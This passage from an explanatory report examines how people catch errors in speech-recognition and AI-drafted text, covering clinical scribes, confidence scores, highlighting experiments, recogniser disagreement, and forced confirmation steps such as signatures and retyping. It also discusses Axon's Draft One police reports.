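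No study described here tested whether people catch more wrong doses when the dose appears in its own field than when it appears in a paragraph, and the related evidence is mixed. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of 2.5 million prescriptions in which the design of the record system strongly influenced prescribing safety. That shows layout matters, but not that fields are better than prose. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students entered medicines on an ordering screen and still missed about half the unsafe ones when they had no alerts. Catching those errors required pharmacological knowledge, though, whereas catching a recognition error usually requires only remembering what was said or having a recording.

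Fields can also introduce errors. Hodgson and colleagues saw dictated text land in the wrong field, and O'Kane and colleagues warn that software can map a finding to the wrong tooth. A field also removes context that might have exposed an error. The mistake in "apply cetirizine to the dry patches" is no longer apparent when the screen shows only "Drug: cetirizine". Showing the original sentence beside the field would restore that context. Users may also read the rest of the note less carefully if the fields seem to contain everything that matters.

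Another safeguard is to record a critical item in two forms. O'Kane and colleagues advise dentists to identify a tooth both by its code, such as LR6, and in words, as the "lower right first permanent molar". The code for the matching tooth on the left, LL6, sounds similar, but the words are much harder to confuse. If a recogniser gets each form wrong 1% of the time, independently, the two will disagree in about 2% of cases, which a reader or a program can notice without hearing the recording. Both will be wrong in only one case in 10,000. However, a language model drafting the note might silently make the two forms agree, and could choose the wrong one, so the comparison should use the transcript.

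### One wrong dose on two screens

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease that causes stiff, painful shoulders, and says, "We'll start prednisolone, fifteen milligrams a day." The recogniser writes "fifty", and the ninth sentence of the scribe's 12-sentence note reads "Started prednisolone 50 mg daily." Doctors prescribe 50 mg of this steroid for other conditions, so the dose doesn't look absurd.

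One screen shows the whole note above an "Accept" button. The other shows five fields (patient name, drug, dose, side of the body and allergies), each with a button that plays the matching audio.

| To catch the error, the doctor must | Whole note with "Accept" | Five fields with audio |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dose | Read as far as the ninth sentence, although "Accept" works without reading | Look at the box labelled "Dose" |
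| Take in the number | Read "50" in the middle of a familiar kind of sentence | Read "50 mg" on its own |
| Question it | Remember saying 15, or realise that 50 is too high for this disease | Do the same, or play the audio as a routine check |
| Settle it | Rely on memory, or find the right moment in the recording if one exists | Listen for a few seconds |
| Correct it | Edit the sentence | Change the number |

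The most important difference is in the third row. A doctor shown the whole note has to suspect the dose before checking it, but one who is shown the fields and routinely plays every clip can find the error without suspecting it. Playing five five-second clips takes 25 seconds, which is realistic for many visits, while replaying a ten-minute conversation is not. A doctor who accepts the five boxes after a glance loses this advantage and is helped only by the clearer layout.

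The audio button also has to play the right moment. If the doctor first said "twenty" and then changed it to "fifteen", a clip of the first mention would be misleading. On a poor recording, a doctor who sees "50 mg" might hear "fifty" even if the spoken word was "fifteen", so it would be safer to play the clip before showing the number. When the doctor corrects the field, the software has to correct the ninth sentence too, or the signed note will contain both doses.

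## Confidence scores, thresholds and highlighting

Separate fields direct the doctor to the same items in every note, whether or not those items are likely to be wrong. Software can instead use confidence scores to direct the user to doubtful words. Many recognisers give each word a score between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the chance that the word is right. The software can then underline every word that scores below a set threshold. If the scores were reliable, a user could check the few underlined words and skim the rest.

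### Where a confidence score comes from

At each step, a recogniser calculates a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest confidence score is the probability of the token that ends up in the transcript:

confidence(*y*) = exp(*s*_y) / Σ exp(*s*_v)

where *s*_y is that token's raw score and the sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary. Many words consist of several tokens, so the software has to combine their scores. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, use the mean, and list the lowest score and the product among the alternatives.

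The choice can decide whether a word gets a mark. Suppose a recogniser writes "hydroxyzine" as "hydro", "xy" and "zine", with confidence scores of 0.98, 0.55 and 0.99. The mean is 0.84, the lowest score is 0.55 and the product is 0.53. With a threshold of 0.8, a program that uses the mean leaves the word unmarked, although the recogniser was nearly undecided about the part that separates it from other drugs. (These scores are invented.)

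Scores tend to be too high partly because the recogniser calculates each token's probability given the text before it. After "hydroxy", the last token, "zine", is likely regardless of what the doctor said. The same can happen with whole words in a stock phrase, so a recogniser may give high scores to a sentence that nobody spoke. Neural networks are also often overconfident. Jia and Van hamme add that the language model and the search for the best sentence distort the scores further.

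Beam search can also make a score too low. It picks the sentence with the best total score, which may include a token that was only the second choice at that point. Such a token cannot score above 0.5, because the first choice is at least as probable and the two cannot add up to more than 1. More generally, a token ranked *r*th cannot score above 1/*r*. A correct word can therefore score 0.5 or lower when the evidence for it comes from the rest of the sentence.

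Users of commercial services often can't tell how the provider calculated the confidence score. In *ConFides*, Ha, Lim and colleagues (2024) describe a transcript viewer for intelligence analysts that uses Amazon's speech recogniser and underlines words according to their confidence scores. They warn analysts not to treat the scores as the truth, because Amazon keeps its scoring method confidential.

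Ha and colleagues' own demonstration shows how hard that advice is to follow. An analyst searches President Nixon's secret White House recordings for the date two pandas would arrive from China. The transcript gives "April 1st" a confidence of 100%, and the analyst decides not to play the audio. Another line names four cities with scores of 93% to 100%. The analyst listens to this one because of its odd-looking grammar, not its scores, and learns that the pandas will go to Washington instead. The researchers had not yet tested the viewer in a user study.

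### Calibration

Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often the words are correct, so that 90% of the words with a score of 0.9 are correct. To measure this, researchers group words with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its share of correct words. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group.

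For one recogniser on clear audiobook recordings, Jia and Van hamme found that word confidence scores differed from actual accuracy by 1.67 percentage points on average, but by as much as 17.91. The average is low because most words in such recordings have high scores and are correct. But thresholds are meant to deal with the doubtful words, and a score of 0.8 would mislead users if words with that score were correct only 62% of the time.

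Jia and Van hamme reduced the two figures to 0.35 and 8.17 with a very small neural network. For each word, the network uses the word's score, the rank of its lowest-ranked token, its number of tokens, and the total scores of the words before and after it. They trained it on transcripts in which they knew which words were correct. It adds less than a tenth of a millisecond per utterance, so the delay is negligible. However, it can't score a deleted word, because that word isn't in the transcript.

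Well-calibrated scores don't necessarily help users find errors. If a recogniser gets 94% of words right and gives every word a score of 0.94, its scores are perfectly calibrated but can't be used to tell which words are wrong. To be useful for highlighting, scores also have to be lower for wrong words than for right ones.

### When it is worth asking

Raising the threshold makes the software mark more words, so it misses fewer errors but also marks more correct text. The best threshold depends on how much time and effort a check takes and how much harm an error does.

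Let *p* be the chance that a word is right, *c* the cost of asking the user to check it, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *d* the chance that a user who is asked catches the error. The cost and the loss have to be in the same unit, such as seconds of work. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With a check, the user spends *c* and still misses some errors, so the expected total is *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. Asking is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller:

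*c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* < (1 − *p*)*L*

*c* < (1 − *p*)*dL*

*p* < 1 − *c*/(*dL*)

The table applies this rule with *c* set at 1 and invented values for the rest.

| Loss from an uncaught error (*L*) | Chance that the user catches it (*d*) | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.998 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 (never ask) |

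In the first three rows, the software asks a poor checker less often than a good one, because each question takes the poor checker just as much time but prevents less harm. If users miss nine errors in ten even when asked, improving how they check will do more good than asking them more often.

The last two rows show that using one threshold for a whole transcript is wasteful. A dose might need checking even at a confidence of 0.995, while a misheard "well" at the start of a sentence may not be worth checking at any score. The same reasoning applies to whether a voice assistant should ask a question aloud.

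The rule needs confidence scores that match actual accuracy. Suppose the threshold is 0.98 and the recogniser gives a word 0.99, but words with that score are right only 95% of the time. The score is above the threshold, so the software doesn't ask the user to confirm the word. Asking would have added a loss of 1 but prevented an expected loss of 2.5 (0.05 × 0.5 × 100).

It also assumes that users catch no errors unless asked. Users who read the text anyway will find some, so *d* should be only the increase in the chance of catching an error that comes from asking. If a mark raises the chance from 80% to 90%, the threshold for a loss of 100 falls from 0.989 to 0.90. The value of *d* may also fall over time, because people who see many false alarms may stop taking the marks seriously.

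### Nine recognisers and 36 editors

In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann measured how well current confidence scores separate right words from wrong ones. They ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine recognisers. For each transcript, they found the threshold that best balanced precision (the share of marked words that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words that are marked). The table shows results for five of the nine recognisers.

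| Recogniser | Word error rate | Average best threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Across all nine, precision ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 and recall from 0.36 to 0.64. At Whisper's precision and recall, a transcript with 30 wrong words would get about 34 marks, with 16 on errors and 18 on correct words. The other 14 errors would be unmarked.

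Results in everyday use would probably be worse. The researchers chose each threshold after comparing the transcript with a correct version, which a real program cannot do. The best threshold also varied considerably between transcripts, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for Whisper. The figures also leave out deletions, since a missing word has no confidence score.

The scores were more useful for finding transcripts with many errors than for finding individual wrong words. For every recogniser, transcripts with lower average confidence had more errors, and for IBM's the correlation was −0.88. The correlation between a single word's score and its correctness was never above 0.54. A clinic might therefore get more use from the average score, for instance by having a person listen in full to the recordings with the lowest averages.

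Kuhn and his colleagues then tested whether marking words with wavy red underlines, like those of a spellchecker, helps people correct text. Thirty-six native German speakers each corrected three Whisper transcripts, one without marks, one marked at a balanced threshold and one marked at a threshold of 0.99. The balanced threshold marked about 4% of the words and the 0.99 threshold marked 13–21%. Since the transcripts had word error rates of 5.5–6.3%, more than half the marks at the 0.99 threshold must have been on correct words.

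| Marking | Average reduction in word errors |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Balanced threshold | 48% |
| High threshold | 45% |

The differences were not statistically significant. Participants rated the balanced marks as more correct and more useful than the heavy ones, but only 18 preferred the balanced marks, and 16 preferred no marks. These reported preferences add up to 40, so a few people may have named two. Most of the caption readers in Berke's experiment also preferred no marks. Of the 16 participants who commented on the marks in the present study, ten found them irritating and seven said they had come to ignore them.

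The marks had little chance to help in this test, because participants had to correct the text while the recording played and could not replay it. The recordings averaged 466 words in three minutes. At an error rate of 6%, that is one error every six or seven seconds, and participants in Sperber's experiment took about four seconds to retype a single word. Some people may have seen errors they had no time to fix. Kuhn and colleagues chose this design so that differences in how long people were willing to work would not hide the effect of the marks. They think the scores are too poor to help with unhurried editing either, but they did not test this.

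Sperber's experiment offers some support for that view. The editors could replay every segment, and showing doubtful words in red barely changed the final error rate.

### What marks do to unmarked errors

Marks can change which errors people find without changing how many. The overall detection rate depends on recall, *r*:

detection rate = *r* × (share of marked errors found) + (1 − *r*) × (share of unmarked errors found)

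Suppose a user finds 50% of the errors in a transcript that has no marks. If the software marks half the errors, the user finds 70% of those but only 30% of the others. The total is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30%, which is still 50%. If an experiment's results included only the total, the marks would appear to have no effect.

Vertanen and Kristensson found roughly this pattern in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008). Sixteen people read short paragraphs aloud, then looked for errors in the recogniser's version without seeing the original. They checked 20 paragraphs in plain text and 20 with red underlining that became stronger as confidence fell. Clicking on an error corrected it automatically, so the experiment measured how well people found errors rather than how fast they typed.

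| Errors | Found in plain text | Found with underlining on |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81% | 84% |
| Low confidence (visibly underlined) | 81% | 92% |
| High confidence (not visibly underlined) | 82% | 71% |

The 11-point rise for underlined errors was statistically significant, but the 11-point fall for errors that were not underlined could be chance (p = 0.085). If the fall is real, participants probably trusted the underlining and read the unmarked words less carefully, which would make these misses omission errors. Participants clicked on correct words slightly less often with underlining than without, so they were not simply clicking on everything red. Checking took about as long in both conditions.

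In the plain-text column, where nothing was underlined, people found 81% of the low-confidence errors and 82% of the high-confidence ones. The low-confidence errors were therefore no easier to spot on their own, as they might have been if more of them were nonsense. In the German experiment, with balanced marking, the odds that participants changed a word with a marked error were 2.64 times those for an unmarked one. If half the errors were marked and participants found half of all errors, they would have found about 62% of the marked errors and 38% of the unmarked ones. The experiment had no plain-text comparison, so some of that difference could have existed without the marks.

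The figures from 2008 also suggest how good a confidence score has to be. They are consistent if the software visibly underlined about 62% of the errors (0.62 × 92% + 0.38 × 71% = 84%). Detection rose as much for marked errors as it fell for unmarked ones, so marks help overall only if they cover more than half the errors. With the recall that Kuhn and colleagues measured, 0.36 to 0.64, the same gains and losses would change the detection rate by between −3 and +3 percentage points. An experiment with 36 people could easily miss an effect of that size. This calculation uses data from a different task and a much older recogniser, so the break-even point for current products is uncertain.

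Highlighting can matter even when the total number of missed errors stays the same, because it changes which errors are missed. Users who rely on highlighting miss more of the errors to which the recogniser gave high confidence scores than users without it do, and these may be the errors that read most naturally. If a recogniser transcribes "hydralazine" as "hydroxyzine" with high confidence, the wrong drug name isn't underlined, and the underlining of other words makes it look as if it has been checked.

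Most kinds of marking handle missing words poorly. Vertanen and Kristensson addressed this with a score that compared each word with the possibility that the speaker had said nothing at that point. The screen showed an underlined space where the recogniser had left a gap but a word was fairly likely. This could in principle draw attention to the missing "no" in "has no pain", but participants found 73% of deletions both with and without the marking.

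Earlier experiments add little evidence about highlighting. Kuhn and colleagues cite Moira Burke, Brian Amento and Philip Isenhour's 2006 work on voicemail transcripts as evidence that highlighting doubtful words can slightly improve accuracy without changing editing speed. But according to Vertanen and Kristensson, Burke's team shaded the text so that readers could ignore doubtful words, and never compared shaded with unshaded transcripts. If so, the work cannot show that shading improved accuracy. Vertanen and Kristensson also cite an experiment by Suhm and colleagues in which highlighting made no difference to correction speed. A quarter of the words in that experiment were wrong, so users may have checked every word, highlighted or not.

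### Slowing down doubtful read-backs

When software reads a transcription aloud, it can signal low confidence by changing how the voice reads the text. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) had 48 sighted people record phrases of five to ten words, hear the recogniser's version once, and say whether it matched. The recogniser got 15% of the words wrong, partly because half the phrases contained a rare word or name.

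When the confidence score for a phrase was below 0.93, the software either read the whole phrase at 140 words a minute instead of the normal 200, or played a beep first. In the other two conditions, it read every phrase at the same speed.

| Read-back | Correct judgements | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed for all phrases | 80% | 4.52 seconds |
| Slow speed for all phrases | 76% | 5.43 seconds |
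| Slow speed for uncertain phrases only | 85% | 4.85 seconds |
| Beep before uncertain phrases | 79% | 5.42 seconds |

Slowing only the uncertain phrases was significantly better than slowing all of them. Its five-point advantage over normal speed (p = 0.1) and six-point advantage over the beep (p = 0.2) were not statistically significant. Most products use normal speed, and the experiment suggests that selective slowing might improve them but doesn't establish that it would. It would also add a third of a second per phrase.

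Any real benefit from slowing the voice could come from clearer speech or from the hint that something is wrong. In a pilot test, the 0.93 threshold caught 85% of the phrases with errors and correctly passed 75% of the others. A listener who ignored the words and answered "wrong" whenever the voice slowed down would therefore be right between 75% and 85% of the time, depending on how many phrases contained errors. The participants scored 85%, the top of that range. The beep gave the same hint without making the words clearer. Participants scored lower with it, which slightly favours clearer speech as the explanation, but the difference may be due to chance.

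Judging that a phrase is wrong is easier than finding the mistake. Across all four conditions, participants located only 49% of the errors, although the correct phrase was on the screen. They found most of the deletions, 49% of the substitutions and almost none of the insertions. Someone checking a long letter has to locate the errors, but there were too few in each condition to show whether slowing helped people do this.

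Nowrin and Vertanen used one threshold for everyone. They suggest that software could instead adjust it for each user, based on which earlier phrases they had corrected. That would work only for errors the user noticed. If someone missed every error with a high confidence score, their corrections would provide no evidence that the threshold should change.

### Disagreement between recognisers

A second recogniser can provide a check that doesn't depend on the first one's confidence scores. A word is probably right if several systems produce it, and someone should listen to the recording where they differ. Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, tested this with eight recognisers on 50 medical education recordings from YouTube. Their software aligned the eight transcripts, took the most common word at each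 position, and counted how many systems had produced it. One person then corrected the transcripts against the audio and found 4,914 errors, which the researchers compared with the counts.

All eight systems agreed on slightly more than half the words. Only 0.6% of words were wrong where seven or eight systems agreed, compared with 56.3% where three or fewer did. The next table uses the reported rates to estimate what a reviewer would face in a typical recording of about ten minutes, with 1,560 words and 100 errors.

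| Mark a word when | Words marked | Errors marked | Errors left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer systems agree | 44 | 25 | 75 |
| 5 or fewer agree | 282 | 82 | 18 |
| 6 or fewer agree | 446 | 94 | 6 |

The last setting catches nearly all the errors, but it marks more than a quarter of the text, and about four in five marks are on correct words. That is a much heavier load than the high threshold in the German experiment, which participants already found excessive. The middle setting has a precision of about 0.29 and a recall of 0.82. Its F1 score, which Kuhn and colleagues used to balance the two on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.43, compared with 0.33 to 0.55 for ordinary confidence scores. The comparison is rough because the recordings were different, but it doesn't suggest that disagreement is clearly better. The main advantage of disagreement is that it can reach a high recall at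 all.

A better choice of recognisers might reduce the false alarms. Three of the eight matched the consensus of the others on only 72–77% of words. If their mismatches were independent, at least two of the three would disagree with the rest on about 17% of words. Two disagreements are enough to trigger a mark at the last setting, even if the five better systems are unanimous. Some of the mismatches were only about punctuation. Removing the weak systems would also change how many errors the method catches, so a hospital would have to choose a new threshold for its own combination of recognisers.

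Unlike a confidence score, disagreement between recognisers can also expose a missing word. If one recogniser drops the "no" from "has no pain" and the other seven keep it, the gap is obvious. Disagreement should also expose many hallucinations, since different recognisers are unlikely to invent the same sentence, but Karbalaie and colleagues did not report separate results for hallucinations.

The method cannot find an error that all the systems share. This happened with 78 of the 4,914 errors, or 1.6%. The true share may be higher, because the person who corrected the transcripts also consulted the consensus text to make sure nothing was missing. Someone who has seen the version eight recognisers agreed on may then hear it in the recording. Karbalaie and colleagues suggest also checking a random sample of the unmarked words, which would show users how often such words are wrong.

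The recordings were prepared talks by one speaker with fairly clean sound. In a real consultation, with noise and people interrupting each other, recognisers would probably disagree more often and mark more of the text. Running several systems also costs more than running one, and may require sending a patient's recording to several companies.

Karbalaie and colleagues did not test their marks on users, nor did Jia and Van hamme test their improved scores. A more accurate signal may help less than its accuracy suggests, because users would probably trust it more than the marks people saw in 2008. At the 2008 detection rates, marks that covered 90% of errors would raise the share of errors users find from 81% to about 90%. But if users trusted the marks more and found only 20% of the unmarked errors instead of 71%, they would catch 85% overall, and more than half of the errors left in the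 text would be unmarked.

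## Forced confirmation steps

With a forced confirmation step, the software won't file the text until the user does something, so users can't ignore the step as many ignore an underlined word. But software can't force anyone to pay attention, and some required actions are much better evidence than others that the user read the text.

| What the step demands | What it shows | How to satisfy it without reading |
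|---|---|---|
| Clicking "Confirm" | The user saw a button | Click |
| Signing a statement of review | The user knows who is responsible | Type a name |
| Waiting until the button works | The text was on the screen for that long | Do something else in the meantime |
| Retyping a critical item | The user looked at the item or remembered it | Copy it from the draft |
| Changing a minimum share of the words | The text changed | Delete or move a paragraph |
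| Removing an error planted on purpose | The user read as far as the error | Look only for the odd sentence |

Retyping reveals the most errors when users have to enter the information without seeing it in the draft. If a doctor dictates "15 mg" and the software transcribes it as "50 mg", the doctor could copy the wrong dose from the screen. If the doctor has to enter the dose before the draft appears, the software can compare the two and flag the mismatch.

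### When the answer is nearly always yes

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Suppose 95 of 100 drafts are right. Someone who clicks "yes" without reading gives the correct answer 95 times, and usually nobody tells them about the other five. The next 20 drafts will all be correct 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If a proper check takes two minutes, checking all 100 drafts takes 200 minutes and finds at most five faulty ones, so clicking soon becomes automatic.

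In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people answer the same pop-up dialog repeatedly, then changed the text in one of its fields. Only about a third as many people responded to the change after many repetitions as after a few. Repetition did not reduce the share who responded in two versions of the dialog that required people to interact with the field itself before continuing. This favours confirmation steps that require users to interact with the critical text over a button beneath it.

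The same thing happens outside the laboratory. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps that triggered privacy warnings. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts they saw when prescribing. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in the same visit. But their response to a newly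 introduced alert did not decline over time, so the number of alerts may matter more than how long a clinician has been seeing them.

Well-chosen alerts do better. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial that limited alerts to cases where the recommendation was clear and widely accepted. Prescribers changed their order after 83 of 243 alerts (34%) about a group of blood thinners.

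Suppose five of every 100 draft transcripts are faulty. If users had to confirm every draft, "No" would be the right answer to one prompt in 20. If software could instead pick out 20 drafts that included four of the faulty ones, and prompt users only on those, "No" would be the right answer to one prompt in five, and users would have more reason to read the drafts. The fifth faulty draft would go through without a prompt.

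### Signing for the text

A confirmation step can also require the user's name. Draft One, made by the American company Axon, transcribes the audio from police officers' body cameras and drafts a report from it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), officers must type their name under a statement before they can submit the report or copy the whole draft. By default, they declare that they have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits, believe it matches their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

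Officers signing the statement are asked to compare the draft with their memory, but reading the draft may have changed that memory. Checking the draft against the recording would be safer, and Draft One shows the transcript and the footage beside the text. But when a department creates a new user role, permission to view the footage is off by default. Unless an administrator changes the setting, someone in that role can still generate and sign for a draft with only the machine's transcript to check it against.

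Officers may also sign before they edit. A police spokesman in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword (2025) that officers typically copy the draft, paste it into a word processor and make their changes there. Draft One prompts for the signature when the officer copies the text, so an officer who works this way confirms that the review is finished before making any changes.

Several laws and professional rules require a review. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes two state laws on police reports drafted with AI. Utah requires a disclaimer and a certification that the author reviewed the report for accuracy. California requires a disclaimer and makes agencies keep the AI's first draft and a record of later changes. In medicine, NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes calls for clinicians to review and correct the output before it enters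 the record. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, holds physicians responsible for their use of AI.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. The rule does not apply yet, and plain transcription software may fall outside the high-risk category. Because the rule requires only that people can be aware of the bias, a provider could comply with a warning and a training video, without measuring how many errors users catch.

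It is uncertain whether stressing responsibility makes people check better. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In earlier flight simulations, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already feel responsible.

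Doctors are probably more like the pilots. They were already legally responsible for the dictated notes from 2016, yet they signed 7.4% of them with a transcriptionist's question marks still in them. Being responsible also doesn't help people who check and still miss the error, as the confident listeners in Hong's tests did.

A signature settles who is responsible for the text, but less clearly when nobody keeps the draft. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, points out that an officer accused of lying in a report could blame the AI, and that Axon's Draft One kept no record at the time of which words it had written. Axon argues in its answers to customers that officers already sign reports they did not write, for example after phoning in the details. In that case, though, the officer supplied the content and someone else typed it.

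Signing a wrong report can have serious consequences for the officer too. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a memo from prosecutors in King County, Washington, about an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who testifies that such a report is accurate is wrong, and defence lawyers can bring up the error in later cases. The prosecutors decided not to accept any reports written with AI.

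### A click compared with retyping

The closest controlled comparison of clicking with retyping comes from hospitals, where doctors sometimes order a drug or test for the wrong patient because they have the wrong record open. *Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders* (Adelman, Kalkut et al., 2013) reports a trial that randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. One group had to click to confirm the patient's identity in an alert, another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before ordering, and the third ordered as usual.

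To count errors, the researchers looked for orders that a clinician had cancelled within minutes and then placed for another patient. They checked 223 of these retract-and-reorder events and found that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. The trial covered about 902,000 ordering sessions.

| Step | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, compared with no step | Added time per session |
|---|---|---|
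| Click | 16% lower (95% confidence interval 2–28%) | 0.5 seconds |
| Retyping | 40% lower (29–50%) | 6.6 seconds |

Retyping prevented far more errors than a click, but it took more time per error prevented. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* cites estimates that clinicians place more than 99.9% of orders for the right patient. Suppose one session in 1,000 goes wrong. In 10,000 sessions, the click would prevent 1.6 of the ten errors and take 83 minutes in total, or 52 minutes per error prevented. Retyping would prevent four and take 18 hours, or about four and a half hours per error prevented. That may be worthwhile for an order that could kill someone, but it would be unreasonable for a misspelled street name.

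Later studies support the finding that such steps work, though none repeated the randomised comparison. In *Evaluating Serial Strategies for Preventing Wrong-Patient Orders in the NICU* (2017), Adelman, Aschner and colleagues report that wrong-patient orders in newborn intensive care fell by about half after retyping became compulsory. Newborns are easy to mix up because many don't yet have a first name in the record.

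In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested a confirmation dialog with a delay in five emergency departments. Clinicians had to look at the patient's details for at least 2.5 seconds before they could confirm them. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first and were still 25% lower two years later, so habituation apparently reduced the benefit only slightly. But the dialog appeared so often that preventing each error took about an hour and a half of doctors' time.

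All these figures depend on clinicians noticing their own mistakes. A wrong-patient order that nobody cancels doesn't count as an error, so a step that made clinicians more confident and less likely to notice a mistake afterwards would look like an improvement. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023) found this way of measuring errors among the most common in the 15 papers they reviewed in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, and Adelman's group is still developing it, in Spector, Grauer and colleagues' *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (2026).

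Displaying the patient's photograph, which requires no action from the clinician, may work as well as retyping. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders and reports significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the screen showed a photograph, with no extra time for the clinician. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that the odds of a retract-and-reorder event at a children's hospital system were 40% lower when the record had a photograph, the same figure as for retyping. These studies did not assign photographs at random, so patients with and without them may have differed in other ways.

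The advantage of retyping over clicking probably applies to transcripts too, because supplying a fact from memory takes more thought than accepting one on the screen. The 40% figure does not apply, because a patient's identity is a single fact that the clinician usually knows before opening the record, while a 500-word note contains dozens of facts. The software also has no correct version of those facts, only its own draft. It could show where the doctor's typing differs from the draft, but the doctor would still have to decide which was right.

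Time also limits how much a doctor could retype. Retyping five critical items at 6.6 seconds each would take 33 seconds per note, or 11 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. Retyping everything would use up the time that speech recognition saves and might not help much. In Sperber's transcription experiment, people who retyped the whole draft in the space below it produced no fewer errors overall than people who edited it.

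### Deciding before seeing the answer

Some forced steps are designed to make people think for themselves before the machine's answer can influence them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls these cognitive forcing functions. In the study, 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

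Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, in some cases with a note of how confident the AI was. Others had to do one of three things first:

- click a button to ask for the suggestion
- make their own choice, which they could then change
- wait 30 seconds while the screen claimed that the AI was processing the image

The table combines the three forcing designs, because the results did not differ significantly between them.

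| Condition | Picked the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Picked the right ingredient across all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Forced step first | 27% | 48% | 57% |

The forced steps recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points that people lost when the AI misled them. Participants still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

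The last column shows no overall gain, which suggests that the forced steps also did some harm. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The totals imply that accuracy on the questions where the AI was right was about 72% with immediate suggestions and 67% with forced steps. On those figures, if all errors matter equally, forced steps help only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, accuracy would fall by nearly four points. Nobody tested the drop from 72% to 67% for significance, so these estimates are only a rough guide. In a transcript, the equivalent harm would be a doctor changing a correct dose to a misremembered one.

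*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect among veterinary radiologists. Those asked to record a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Committing to an answer first seems to make people more independent of the AI without making them better at telling when it is wrong.

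The 2021 experiment gives mixed evidence for its best-known finding, that people dislike the steps that work best. People who liked and trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong. But average ratings for liking (3.62 out of 5 with forced steps, 3.78 without) and trust did not differ significantly, although people found the forced versions more complex. The steps helped participants who enjoy mental effort more than the rest. When the AI was wrong, the share who made the best overall replacement rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, where the rise could be due to chance.

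Buçinca and colleagues also excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. That was reasonable for the experiment, but it probably removed some people who were clicking without looking, and those are the users for whom it matters most whether a forced step works.

All the participants could look at the photograph while they waited or made their own choice. A doctor waiting 30 seconds for a draft can consult only memory, so the delay would help little unless the software played the critical parts of the recording during it. Making a choice first is easier to adapt, because the doctor could enter the main diagnosis, any new medicine with its dose, and the next step in treatment before the draft opens. The Federation of American Scientists says police departments should decide whether officers may see AI text before writing down their own observations,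 because memory is easily influenced.

### A minimum amount of editing

Draft One can require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in a draft. A department can enforce this minimum or let officers who fall short of it submit the report after a warning. According to the guide, the requirement is meant to make sure officers read and revise the text.

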